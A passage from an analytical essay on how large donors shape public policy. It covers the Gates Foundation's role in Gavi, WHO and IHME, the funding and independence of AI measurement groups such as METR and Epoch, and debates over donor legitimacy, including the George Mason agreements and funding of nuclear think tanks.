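The foundation kept giving, but its share fell. It had given $7.7 billion before its latest pledge, according to CIDRAP's *Gates Foundation pledges $1.6 billion to bolster Gavi's childhood vaccine efforts*. Gavi has received about $30 billion since 2000, not counting its Covid programme (KFF's *The U.S. Government and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2026)), so the foundation supplied roughly a quarter. Governments now pay for most of Gavi's work, but a few of them provide much of that money. Usher (2025) calculated in *Gavi’s dwindling path to USD 9 billion,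 by the numbers* that the foundation and three governments (the United States, Britain and Norway) had supplied 65% of the total.

The board has 27 voting seats:

| Who holds the seats | Seats | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation, WHO, UNICEF, World Bank | 1 each | Permanent |
| Donor governments | 5 | Limited |
| Governments of countries that receive vaccines | 5 | Limited |
| Vaccine companies | 2 | Limited |
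| Civil society groups | 1 | Limited |
| Research and technical institutes | 1 | Limited |
| Independent individuals | 9 | Personal appointments |

The Gates Foundation therefore has less than 4% of the votes for about a quarter of the money. But its seat is permanent, whereas donor governments divide their five seats among themselves according to what each has pledged, as Ravelo (2026), in *Scoop*, reports. The foundation also has influence outside the boardroom. Gavi says that the foundation helps gather the market data behind its decisions, and in June 2025 the foundation co-hosted the summit where governments made their pledges for the next five years. Other board members know that they will have to ask it for money again. (Whether a private foundation should have such a seat at all is a separate question.)

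### How Gavi buys vaccines

Gavi pools demand from dozens of countries, and UNICEF places the orders. A manufacturer that can count on large orders for several years has a reason to build a factory and accept a lower price. The price of a vaccine against five diseases, including diphtheria and hepatitis B, fell from $3.60 a dose in 2004 to $1.20 in 2020. Gavi can't take credit for the whole drop, because vaccines often get cheaper as more companies learn to make them, but a guaranteed market probably attracted some of those companies.

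Pooled orders don't help much when no company has built enough capacity to supply poor countries. For the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia, donors tried an advance market commitment. They promised to pay extra for the first doses if manufacturers delivered a suitable vaccine and countries asked for it. Companies got $7 for each early dose and agreed to sell later ones for no more than $3.50. Governments put up most of the $1.5 billion in funding, and the Gates Foundation contributed $50 million.

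Gavi also borrows against governments' promises of future funding. Some governments sign binding agreements to pay over many years, and a separate body sells bonds that these payments will eventually repay, so Gavi gets the cash at once. The interest is an extra cost, but children get vaccinated sooner, and a future government can't easily back out.

The countries that receive vaccines also pay part of the cost. The poorest contribute $0.20 a dose, or 7% of the $2.90 price of an HPV vaccine. When a country leaves the World Bank's low-income group, its payment rises by 15% a year. Once its national income passes $1,820 per person, it has eight years to take over the full cost. By 2025, 19 countries had done so, according to KFF.

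### What Gavi did for vaccination and child deaths

Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019), in *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, used difference-in-differences, the same basic method as the study of Manne's judges. They compared 51 countries that were eligible for Gavi support throughout with 37 slightly richer countries that never were, using data from 1995 to 2016. They estimate that Gavi raised coverage of the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine (DPT) by 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 17.5) and measles vaccine coverage by 9 points (3.6 to 14).

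Some governments had a reason to exaggerate how many children they vaccinated, because Gavi paid them by that number. Jaupart and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with household surveys, where interviewers ask about each child. The increases were 8 percentage points for DPT and 11 for measles, so false reporting can't explain most of the effect. They also checked HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, which Gavi wasn't targeting in those years, and found no effect.

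The results on deaths are less secure. Gavi support was associated with 12.2 fewer deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births, compared with a starting average of 101. But that estimate was 22.5 before the researchers controlled for schooling, urbanization and political rights. Since those controls removed almost half of the effect, further controls might shrink it more. In the 30 countries closest to each other in income, the estimate falls to 5.2 with a standard error of 4.3, which chance could easily explain. The effect on DPT coverage holds up in a similar comparison, at about 14 percentage points.

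Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues' *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (2019) compared countries just below and just above Gavi's original income limit of $1,000 per person. These countries were much alike except that only those below the limit got support, so any difference in their vaccination rates was probably due to Gavi. Gavi sent enough hepatitis B vaccine for about 75% of infants, but the study found that vaccination rose by less than 10 percentage points. According to the Center for Global Development's *Understanding Gavi’s Impact on Vaccination Rates*, many of the vaccines went to people who would have got them anyway.

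Jaupart and colleagues reply that few countries are near the limit, so this method could easily miss a real effect. When they applied their own method to similar groups of countries, they found increases about half the size of their main estimates. Dykstra and colleagues accept that Gavi may have done much more for the poorest countries and for newer vaccines.

The newest estimate, from Shastry and Tortorice (2025), in *Effective Health Aid*, avoids comparing richer countries with poorer ones. It uses the fact that Gavi started paying for different vaccines in different countries at different times. Their 2021 draft explains the idea with Senegal and Niger. Gavi began to fund a measles-rubella vaccine in Senegal in 2013. Between 2011 and 2015, measles vaccination there rose by 5.6 points, while coverage of BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine that Gavi didn't fund, rose by 1.8. In Niger, where Gavi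 funded neither vaccine in those years, both rose by 7.4 points. The estimated effect of Gavi is then

$$(5.6 - 1.8) - (7.4 - 7.4) = 3.8 \text{ points}$$

Subtracting BCG vaccination removes the effect of anything that helped all vaccination in Senegal, such as better roads or a more capable health minister. The comparison with Niger shows whether measles vaccination would have increased relative to BCG vaccination without Gavi. The full analysis combines many such comparisons.

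| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaupart and colleagues | Eligible countries with slightly richer ineligible ones | DPT coverage up 12 points, measles up 9; 12 fewer deaths under five per 1,000 births |
| Dykstra and colleagues | Countries just below and just above the income limit | Small increases for cheap, existing vaccines |
| Shastry and Tortorice | Vaccines with and without Gavi funding, across countries and years | Coverage up 2–5 points overall and 10–20 for newer vaccines; 1 fewer child death from related causes per 1,000 births |

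Shastry and Tortorice think the reductions in deaths that Jaupart and colleagues found are suspiciously large, and suggest that child mortality was already falling faster in the eligible countries before Gavi existed. Jaupart and colleagues had tested for this and found no significant difference, but they had only five years of data from before Gavi.

The three studies disagree less than it first seems, because Gavi made the most difference where nobody else was going to pay. About 70% of children in Jaupart's countries were already getting DPT and measles vaccines in the late 1990s, so Gavi's money often replaced someone else's. But hardly any poor country had vaccines against pneumococcus or rotavirus, a major cause of deadly diarrhoea.

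The estimated costs are much further apart. Jaupart and colleagues estimate that saving a child's life cost $118, but this is hard to reconcile with their other numbers. They say their results imply about 9 million lives saved, which at $118 each would have cost just over $1 billion. Gavi was spending almost $1.5 billion a year from 2013, so its spending in the last four years of the study period alone comes to more than $600 for each of those lives.

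Shastry and Tortorice estimate 1.5 million lives saved at about $9,000 each, a figure donors should take more seriously. It is still much less than rich countries spend to save a life, and it leaves out some benefits, such as the cancers that the HPV vaccine will prevent decades from now. The draft gave a range of $3,940 to $15,757, which conveys the uncertainty better than a single number.

### How much credit belongs to the donor

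Gavi reports more than 20 million deaths averted since 2000, according to KFF, or about fourteen times Shastry and Tortorice's estimate. Gavi's number covers more years and more age groups. It also measures something different, because models of this kind mostly estimate how many people would have died without the vaccine, while Shastry and Tortorice estimate how many would have died without Gavi.

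If a country already vaccinates 70% of its infants and Gavi starts paying for all the doses, coverage might rise to 75%. Gavi would then be paying to vaccinate 75 infants in every 100, but only five of them would be vaccinated because of Gavi. The government may spend the money it saves on clinics or soldiers, which is also an effect of Gavi's funding but is much harder to trace.

The Gates Foundation's part is harder still to estimate. Credit in proportion to its money would give it a quarter of the 1.5 million lives, or about 375,000. But if governments would never have created Gavi without the founding grant, all 1.5 million lives depended on the foundation as well as on the governments that provided most of the money. Shares of credit counted this way can add up to more than 100%. If governments would have created something similar five years later, the foundation's early money made the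 work start five years sooner, and its later gifts paid for whatever other donors wouldn't have covered.

Nobody has measured which of these is closest to the truth. The failure of the Children's Vaccine Initiative suggests that the UN agencies needed a push. But some governments seem to have been interested already. Governments joined very quickly, and *Beyond the headline* (Welch and Laub, 2026) mentions that Jonas Gahr Støre, now Norway's prime minister, was personally involved in creating Gavi. Gavi probably started earlier and grew larger because of the foundation, but how much is a guess. A full estimate of the foundation's effect would also subtract what the governments' money would have achieved elsewhere in their aid budgets.

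A donor deciding on the next gift needs to know what one more dollar would buy, rather than the average cost per life saved so far. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, approached this question by estimating Gavi's funding shortfall, asking which vaccines Gavi would cut back first, and then valuing those vaccines. If Gavi protects its best programmes, the next dollar will do less good than the average one.

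### The Global Fund

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria opened in 2002 on a similar plan. The Gates Foundation had pledged $100 million the year before, but governments took the lead much earlier than they did at Gavi and have supplied more than 90% of the money. Private foundations share one of the board's 20 votes.

The foundation mattered more in a crisis. In 2011 some governments held back payments after auditors found that recipients had misused grants, and the Fund cancelled a round of new funding. In January 2012 the foundation gave the Fund a $750 million promissory note that it could quickly turn into cash. A single patron can decide faster than a parliament, so it may be most useful to an institution when governments become reluctant to give.

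The Fund says its partnership has saved 70 million lives. The problem with Gavi's figure is worse here, because the US government's HIV programme was paying for the same drugs in many of the same countries. So Gavi is better evidence of what a donor-founded institution adds.

### Earmarked money at the World Health Organization

WHO belongs to its member governments, and the Gates Foundation did not found it. The governments pay fixed dues based on wealth and population, and WHO can spend this money freely. But in recent years about four-fifths of WHO's income has come from voluntary contributions, and donors earmark most of these for particular programmes.

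Suppose WHO's member governments approve two programmes, polio and heart disease, that each need $100 million. Dues cover $20 million of each. A donor then gives $80 million for polio, and nobody gives anything for heart disease. The polio programme is now fully funded and the heart disease programme has a fifth of its budget, even though the members valued the two equally. The donor has shifted WHO's spending towards polio without having to argue against heart disease or win a vote.

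Between 2014 and 2023 the Gates Foundation gave WHO more than any government except that of the United States, according to the aid news outlet Devex. Much of this money went to polio. In 2020 the foundation also paid around 35% of the budget of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that includes WHO (*Leveraging global investments for polio eradication to strengthen health systems’ resilience*). *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization*, a review of reform proposals, concludes that WHO's persistent lack of money has given its major donors growing influence over its priorities.

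WHO's members had already adopted the goal of eradicating polio in 1988, before the foundation existed, so the foundation did not simply impose its wishes. It did help keep polio a high priority long after other donors might have lost patience. Governments also earmark their gifts, and have underfunded WHO for decades by refusing to raise their dues. In 2022 they agreed to increase dues in steps until the dues cover half of the core budget, around the end of this decade. That would reduce every large donor's influence over the agenda.

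### Who counts the sick

A foundation can also influence priorities by paying for measurement. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) opened at the University of Washington in 2007 with $105 million from the Gates Foundation, which gave it another $279 million in 2017. Its main product, the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates how much harm each disease does in almost every country.

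The study's basic unit is the disability-adjusted life year. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, with the latter weighted by severity. Dying 30 years early counts as 30, and living for ten years with an illness that has a weight of 0.2 counts as 2. This lets a health minister compare malaria with depression, but the result depends on the weights and on the estimates of who died from what.

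Those estimates can differ widely. For 2010, IHME estimated that malaria killed 1.24 million people, almost twice WHO's estimate of 655,000, which made the disease look more urgent. IHME's estimate included many more adult deaths. Death certificates couldn't settle the disagreement because most of the deaths happened in places that issued few of them.

The foundation's influence comes from having paid one institute, IHME, enough to produce figures for every country each year, so officials and journalists find those figures first. There is no good evidence that the foundation told IHME what to find. Academics with a small grant can criticize IHME's model, but they can't easily build another one. WHO and IHME agreed in 2018 to work more closely, which should reduce confusion but could also make disagreements like the one over malaria harder to see.

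In a memo that became public in early 2008, Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria programme, warned WHO's director-general that the foundation's dominance of malaria research could stifle disagreement among scientists. He wrote that many leading researchers belonged to a "cartel" whose members had an interest in protecting each other's work, which made it hard for WHO to find independent reviewers. He also thought the foundation was pushing WHO to recommend preventive malaria drugs for infants on weak evidence.

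The foundation's defenders could reply that hardly anyone had been paying for malaria research before. In 2010, after more studies, WHO recommended the drugs for infants in some African countries, so Kochi may have been too sceptical about them. His point about reviewers doesn't depend on whether he was right about the drugs, since experts who share a funder can be right about a treatment and still be poor judges of each other's proposals.

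### The case for health systems

Many public health experts object to institutions like Gavi and the Global Fund. A clinic needs nurses, electricity and a reliable supply of ordinary medicines. If donors pay only for vaccines or HIV drugs, nurses may leave general work for better-paid posts in donor programmes, and a small ministry has to write separate reports for each donor. The clinic gets very good at treating the diseases that donors care about, but some patients with other conditions, such as high blood pressure, go untreated.

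From 2023 to early 2026, 62% of Gavi's payments went to vaccine support and 23% to strengthening health systems, according to KFF. Some evidence suggests that this balance is wrong. Jaupart and colleagues found that a dollar of general support raised vaccination rates more than a dollar for new vaccines did. This comparison is weaker than their main result, because Gavi and the countries chose where each kind of money went. Gavi had so little evidence on whether its investments were improving immunization programmes that it commissioned long evaluations in Bangladesh, Mozambique, Uganda and Zambia, according to *How to evaluate the implementation of complex health programmes in low-income settings*.

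The best evidence against the critics comes from a draft by Shastry and Tortorice, who found that coverage of vaccines Gavi didn't fund was rising at around the same time, and that children did not die more often from unrelated causes. Gavi therefore doesn't seem to have taken resources away from other care for young children. But the data don't cover adults with diabetes or cancer, the patients the critics worry about most.

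Vaccines may also suit a specialized institution unusually well. A nurse can give one in seconds, countries benefit from buying together, and protection in one country helps its neighbours. Jaupart and colleagues warn donors not to assume that Gavi's success can be repeated with other kinds of aid.

### What happened when the United States pulled back

The Gates model relies on governments continuing to pay. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO's remaining members approved $4.2 billion for its 2026–27 programmes, about a fifth less than its staff first proposed. Devex reported that other governments would have to at least double their contributions to fill the gap, and many were cutting too. Aid from the main donor countries fell 23% in real terms in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record, according to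 Welch and Laub.

The United States had covered 13% of Gavi's costs, a share that Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, valued at $1.58 billion over five years (Webster (2026), in *Call for Gulf to fill US void in support for childhood vaccines*). Congress kept setting aside $300 million a year for Gavi, but the administration did not pay it, and in January 2026 the country lost its seat on the board. Gavi had asked donors for $11.9 billion for 2026–2030 and announced pledges of over $9 billion, of which only about $6 billion was new. Britain's pledge of $1.7 billion, for example, included $447 million already promised for earlier years.

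The Gates Foundation pledged $1.6 billion to Gavi, slightly less than the $1.8 billion it gave for the previous five years. Its share of Gavi's funding may still have risen because governments gave less, which would make Gavi more dependent on the foundation. The pledge is 18% of the announced total, and about 27% of the new money if the whole pledge was new.

At the end of July 2026 the administration agreed to release $600 million, covering two years. *US says it will not fund WHO through Gavi* (Turan, 2026) reports that Gavi promised in return to work towards replacing vaccines that contain a mercury-based preservative, and that the administration ruled out any American money reaching WHO through Gavi. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has claimed that the preservative causes autism, but studies have found no such link (Semafor, *US aid cuts threaten global malaria fight*, 2026).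 The preservative keeps multi-dose vials free of germs after they are opened. Single-dose vials don't need it, but they cost more and take up more refrigerator space.

*SAD deblokirale 600 miliona dolara za savez Gavi*, from the Serbian outlet Pink, also reports that the United States intends to take back its board seat and make future money conditional on results. The US government, which supplied about an eighth of Gavi's budget, openly demanded changes to the vaccines themselves and got them, at least on paper, whereas critics of global health funding have mostly worried about a private donor's quiet influence.

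The Global Fund has had similar trouble. At its summit in November 2025, donors pledged $11.34 billion towards a target of $18 billion, and the American pledge fell from $6 billion to $4.6 billion. The Fund is now concentrating its money on the poorest countries. Government money has given these institutions some protection, but it has not made them safe. Gavi lost its third-largest donor for a year and a half and kept working because it still had Britain, Norway, Germany and many smaller contributors. Few nuclear policy groups had comparable support from other donors when MacArthur left. The global health institutions will face a harder test when the Gates Foundation itself closes.

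### Who pays for the measurement of AI

AI safety donors have funded organizations somewhat like IHME, including METR and Epoch AI, two nonprofits whose numbers appear regularly in debates about AI policy. The donors have not founded an institution like Gavi, which governments finance and poor countries rely on.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes skilled people. If the model completes half of the tasks that take people two hours, its horizon is two hours. Officials who would learn little from a score on a coding exam can immediately understand a two-hour horizon. Epoch AI's work includes estimating how much computing power companies use to train their models and testing the mathematical ability of models.

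METR relies on donations. Its largest early grant, $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, which brings several wealthy donors together to fund large proposals. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing. Epoch, whose main funder has been Coefficient Giving, also does paid work for companies.

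Governments use these numbers mainly in expert reports and in laws. The International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts with the backing of about 30 countries, draws on work by both METR and Epoch. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and California's new law covers developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup>. Companies have to work out for themselves whether their models exceed these thresholds, so Epoch's public estimates let outsiders check which models probably do. None of this shows that METR or Epoch changed any government's decisions, and nobody seems to have studied whether they did.

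Like IHME, both groups have to estimate what they can't observe. Many countries don't record every death, and AI companies reveal little about how they train their models. By choosing what to study, both groups also influence which issues get attention. A rising line on a chart of software tasks makes it easy to discuss AI systems that work without supervision. No equally famous chart shows the effect of chatbots on teenagers, a problem that may worry more voters.

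They depend on AI companies, a problem that IHME doesn't have in the same form. In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A month later OpenAI announced an impressive score on it, and the public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems and that it was keeping a separate set OpenAI couldn't see, but it admitted that it should have been more open. METR avoids taking such fees, but it still needs companies to let it test models before release, and a company that dislikes its results could stop giving it access.

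Outsiders could at least see how uncertain the malaria figures were, because WHO and IHME had each published an estimate. Governments could help outsiders see the uncertainty in AI figures in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models with public money. If they published their own estimates alongside METR's and Epoch's, legislators could see where the four disagreed before writing any of the numbers into law.

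## By what right donors shape policy

Nobody elects large donors or can easily remove them, because a foundation with an endowment needs neither voters nor customers. Parents in Senegal, for example, can vote out a president who mismanages vaccination, but not Bill Gates, whose foundation has a permanent seat on Gavi's board. Taxpayers also subsidize large donors. The donor in the earlier example who gave $1 million to a charity saved $341,250 in federal tax, which the government has to raise from other people or do without. The gift may influence rules that bind everyone, including taxpayers who helped pay for it and would have opposed it.

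The objection is to this combination. Judges are also unelected and hard to remove, but elected officials choose them and the law limits what they can decide. Companies influence policy too, but they usually have to earn their money from customers first.

Political theorists distinguish two ways of answering such an objection. A claim to input legitimacy rests on the people affected having had a say in the decision, while a claim to output legitimacy rests on the results being good for them. A donor who builds a useful bridge without asking anyone has output legitimacy but not input legitimacy. Global health organizations often have one without the other. Clingendael's *New and old global health actors* observes that the most effective organizations appear to be the least representative and accountable.

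### Reich's case for foundations

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, agrees that foundations are plutocratic but thinks they can still serve democracy. In *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, his Boston Review reply in a debate with foundation presidents, scholars and critics, he says foundations might pay for public goods that the government neglects (pluralism) and test new policies over a long period (discovery). He thinks discovery is the better justification, because ordinary people's donations can also produce pluralism.

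A company rarely pays for an experiment that won't earn a profit, and a politician wants results before the next election. But a foundation could spend fifteen years on a policy trial that may fail. It is also safer from political interference than a public research agency. Reich's example of such interference is a Senate vote to stop the National Science Foundation from funding nearly all political science.

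Reich's defence holds only if foundations take real risks and citizens and officials are free to reject what the experiments produce. He also wants foundations to leave grantees in charge of their own decisions. He favours foundations that spend all their money by a set date, partly because an old foundation with a reputation to protect may become timid.

He also raises that worry in reply to Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, who thought public scrutiny already held foundations to account. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* compares foundations with federal judges, who respond to public opinion although nobody can vote them out. But scrutiny works only if people know what a foundation is doing, and a foundation that fears bad press may avoid the risky experiments that justify its existence.

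Reich doesn't think the size of the largest foundations is a pressing problem. The Gates Foundation gave about $3 billion a year at the time, while American governments spent over $600 billion a year on schools. This comparison understates the foundation's influence, because most school money is already committed to salaries and buildings. A district with a $1 billion budget might have only $5 million for anything new, so a $5 million grant could double what it has for reform.

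Some of the precedents fit Reich's defence well. Carnegie paid for research on securing Soviet weapons years before politicians wanted it, and elected senators then decided whether to use it. The Koch network's campaign against Medicaid expansion doesn't fit, because its donors weren't trying to discover whether expansion worked. Reich says he doesn't know whether foundations deliver enough discovery to justify their subsidy, so he explains what would make a foundation legitimate but doesn't show that many foundations meet that standard.

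### How a generous gift can subordinate people

Emma Saunders-Hastings, also a political theorist, accepts that donors often mean well and sometimes save lives. In a podcast interview about her book *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, she argues that a gift can leave people better off and still give the donor too much control over them (Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022).

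Saunders-Hastings gives an example from school reform. When American states were applying for federal education grants, the Gates Foundation offered help to states that adopted its reform priorities. This gave a donor leverage over education policy, which voters expected state officials to set, even though the foundation wasn't bribing anyone and the officials presumably wanted more money for their schools. She compares this to a campaign donor who gives money expecting a politician to vote a certain way.

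Her other worry is paternalism, which she defines as trying to influence people for their own good in a way that treats their judgment as inferior. A donor can do this without forcing anyone, for example by giving a poor family groceries on the assumption that the family would waste cash. Donating vaccines that are hard to get locally is different, because cash wouldn't buy them. Gavi can therefore answer the charge of paternalism more easily than the complaint about who controls health policy.

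Small donations don't remove the problem entirely. Thousands of people who each give $20 rarely attach conditions, but together they can still shape the lives of people who had no say. Saunders-Hastings thinks much depends on whether the donors are also the people affected.

Saunders-Hastings proposes limiting tax deductions to gifts without restrictions on their use. This would discourage donors from dictating how a school spends its money. It would do little about donors who fund only groups that already agree with them, because those donors don't need to set conditions. She doesn't claim the change would end donors' power, and she doesn't want to hand everything to governments either, because many of them also ignore the people they govern.

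She has suggested public grants for experiments as an alternative to relying on the rich. Citizens would apply, and a jury or a lottery would choose the winners. Reich replied that public research agencies already do something similar, and that foundations do it more cheaply because most of their money is private. He has a point about cost, but the agencies differ from her proposal because they rely on expert reviewers, whereas a lottery would give every applicant the same chance.

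### Would industry otherwise speak alone?

Pluralists, who think good policy comes from competition between organized groups, reply that removing donors would leave influence with the groups that organize most easily, often companies, rather than give citizens an equal voice. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $10 million each and save 100 million consumers $2 each. Consumers would gain twice as much as the companies lost. But each company has a good reason to spend millions on lobbying, while no consumer has a reason to spend more than $2.

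A patron can pay for the lobbying that those consumers would never organize. This is a good argument against restricting donors but not companies, and the 2025 lobbying figures for AI suggest that the imbalance is real. But it doesn't show that the patron wants what the public wants. The Koch network often added money to the side that business already supported. In AI, Anthropic is Public First's largest known donor, so part of the industry is paying for much of the opposition to it.

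Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the preferences of different groups of Americans. They found that business groups and affluent citizens had substantial influence of their own, while average citizens had little or none. Other scholars point out that average and affluent Americans usually want the same policies, which makes it hard to separate the two groups' influence. If Gilens and Page are right, their result supports the pluralists' view of industry but weakens their view of donors, who are among the most affluent citizens.

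### The Gates Foundation and the missing critics

In *The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and Legitimacy in Global Health Governance*, Harman (2016) asks by what right the foundation has power, leaving aside whether it does good. She uses three tests from the political theorist David Beetham. Those with power must follow established rules, they and the people under them must both be able to accept the justification for those rules, and the people under them must publicly show their consent.

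The foundation does well on the first test. It works with WHO and other bodies that have legal authority over global health, and it accepts their rules. But it also helps shape those rules through its grants and board seats, so they constrain it less than they would an outsider.

The second test is harder to pass, because the foundation pays for some of the research and journalism that people use to judge it. It has funded the *Guardian*'s global development pages and health reporting on the American television programme *NewsHour*. Harman thinks such funding pressures journalists to satisfy the foundation, though she doesn't compare their coverage with that of other outlets.

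Governments consent to the foundation's role by signing agreements with it, and universities and UN agencies do so by accepting its money. Harman argues that the foundation is in effect buying their consent. Most of these institutions also belong to a small elite, much of it American, while patients have no comparable way to agree or refuse.

She particularly stresses the lack of open criticism. People in global health talk about a "Bill Chill", in which they guess what the foundation wants, keep their complaints private and rarely go on record. In HuffPost's *Does Bill Gates Have A Legitimacy Problem?*, she says people who avoid criticizing the foundation to protect future research grants are joining the Gates fan club. She thinks public criticism would make the foundation more legitimate by forcing it to justify its choices.

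People who don't criticize the foundation may be afraid of losing money, or they may think it is doing a good job. Harman's evidence that funding discourages criticism consists of anecdotes and off-the-record conversations, and she says an empirical study would be difficult. But American teachers' unions, whose income doesn't depend on the foundation, openly fought its school reforms, which is what we would expect if funding discourages criticism. An anonymous survey could test this better by asking whether grantees criticize the foundation more in private than people without grants do.

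The foundation's output legitimacy is much better, at least for vaccines. If Shastry and Tortorice are right that Gavi saved about 1.5 million lives, many parents might reasonably care more about that than about who chose the vaccine. Their estimate is also more reassuring than one from an institute that the foundation pays, since the foundation would then be partly judging its own work. But good results with vaccines don't justify every other decision the foundation makes, and a mother in Senegal still has no way to correct a bad one.

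Elected governments that act as donors have a similar problem. The Trump administration had a mandate from American voters when it made Gavi promise to work towards replacing vaccines that contain a mercury-based preservative, but the children who get those vaccines live in other countries.

### What the George Mason agreements allowed

In 2018 George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, released agreements it had made between 2003 and 2011 with the Charles Koch Foundation and other donors, who paid for professors at the university's Mercatus Center. According to CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university*, a committee of five chose each professor, and the donors could name two of its members. The Koch Foundation had similar rights to name members of advisory boards, which could recommend firing a professor who fell short of the agreed standards.

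The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, stressed that donors did not control academic decisions, because their nominees were a minority. But two votes out of five can still give donors a lot of influence. Suppose their two nominees vote together and each of the other three members is equally likely to vote either way. The donors' candidate then wins seven times in eight, losing only when all three vote against. Real committees talk before they vote, and the members might all have agreed anyway, so the calculation shows only how much power the agreements made possible.

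The Koch Foundation rejected the accusation. In *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants*, Hardin (2018) wrote that reports of donors having a say in hiring or firing were inaccurate. He said the grants were ten years old and had brought in award-winning teachers and respected researchers. The foundation also told CBS News that its newer agreements had no such provisions. Naming two members of a hiring committee seems to give a donor some say in hiring, although Hardin may have meant that the donors couldn't decide the outcome.

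Other documents concerned the law school, which the university renamed after Antonin Scalia in 2016 in connection with $10 million from the Koch Foundation and $20 million from an anonymous donor. Leonard Leo of the Federalist Society represented that donor. In emails, he asked the dean to meet a prospective student and replied "Great!" to news of a faculty appointment. The faculty had already voted unanimously for that appointment, so the email is evidence of unusual access but not of control.

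The secrecy makes the university's position worse. Cabrera wrote in 2014 that donors did not decide who was hired, and in 2016 he denied that Koch money restricted academic independence. In 2018, Samantha Parsons, a former student who had become an activist, obtained the agreements through a public records request, after the university had refused similar requests for years. Cabrera then admitted that the agreements fell short of the standards he expected.

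The university then reviewed hundreds of gift agreements. The review committee suggested that it had found nothing "egregious", but UnKoch My Campus, the campaign group that Parsons worked for, disagreed. Its report *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) claimed that there was a widespread pattern of donor influence. *George Mason tightens donor rules after uproar over Koch* (Barakat, 2019) reports that the university introduced stricter rules the following spring. But Virginia's Supreme Court ruled later that year that the university's separate fundraising foundation did not have to open its records to the public, so a future donor could still keep some terms private by giving through it.

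The agreements have little input legitimacy, because students, most professors and Virginia's taxpayers had no say in them and didn't know what they contained. Hardin defends the agreements by their output. But hiring good teachers doesn't settle whether the agreements were legitimate, because the university might have hired equally good ones without giving donors two seats.

### What nuclear analysts avoid saying

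Donors can influence experts without a contract. *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022) examines foreign policy think tanks that take money from organizations with a stake in nuclear weapons. It defines these organizations as companies that build or maintain the weapons and governments whose security depends on nuclear deterrence, including every NATO member and Japan.

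The study started with the top 40 think tanks in each of two categories of an international ranking, or 53 without duplicates. It excluded seven that published too little about their funding and one that works on corruption, leaving 45. Of these, 58% listed money from nuclear weapons companies, 91% from governments that rely on deterrence, and 56% from both. These percentages imply that 42 of the 45 had at least one kind of funding, although the study describes such funding as universal in the sample. Some of the other three may be state institutes, which don't need donations from their own governments.

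In 2020 and 2021 the researchers also interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants for funders. All but one or two of the analysts said they had censored themselves, and all nine thought self-censorship was a problem in the field. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers wouldn't like it, one answered "all the time". Direct censorship was rarer, but one analyst resigned after a director cancelled a project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder.

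A former government grant manager said that the government's main deterrent was its ability to refuse future funding, and that recipients knew they might lose their grants if they were "very disloyal".

Egeland and Pelopidas think a third effect, which they call perspective filtering, matters more. Donors fund analysts who already share their views, so those analysts keep their jobs and set the terms of the debate. Nobody has to lie or hold anything back. An analyst who sincerely supports deterrence may write the same report with or without the donor's money, but a critic may never get the funding to write one.

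The researchers did not try to interview a representative sample of analysts. They found some through other interviewees, who may have recommended people with similar complaints. So we can't conclude from the interviews that nearly all nuclear analysts censor themselves. The definition of a nuclear interest is also very broad. A small grant from Norway's foreign ministry to a think tank's Africa programme would count, although it would hardly influence a report on missiles. And the survey leaves out donors who oppose nuclear weapons, whose grantees might also avoid some conclusions, such as that a new warhead would make war less likely.

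The study also can't show what the think tanks would have published without this money. A 2021 Responsible Statecraft article on similar research acknowledges that nobody knows how the millions from such funders affected the think tanks' work, partly because they disclose so little. Think tanks usually reply that they have safeguards. Answering a critic in 2014, the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed to its published funding, its variety of donors, its agreements that donors may not influence conclusions, and the data it puts online so others can check its results.

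AI safety donors could easily have the same filtering effect. A researcher who thinks catastrophic risks are exaggerated is unlikely to get a grant from a donor who wants to reduce them, and may work on something else instead. The field could then look more certain than it should, and a list of grants wouldn't reveal this because it includes only the people donors chose. AI companies have the opposite incentive, to fund researchers who think the risks are exaggerated.

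### Whether knowing the funder changes trust

Disclosure is supposed to help readers decide how much to trust research. Competition law scholars seem to believe this, since their international association revised its disclosure policy over concerns about trust, according to a discussion in ProMarket. The best experiment comes from medicine, where Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave American doctors short summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its funder was a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the government's medical research agency) or not named. Among the 269 doctors who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after a government-funded one.

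The doctors discounted rigorous company-funded trials as well as weak ones, which is a mixed result for supporters of disclosure. Readers clearly notice who paid for a study, but they may rely on that instead of checking the methods. A disclosure can halve a good study's influence without revealing any flaw in it.

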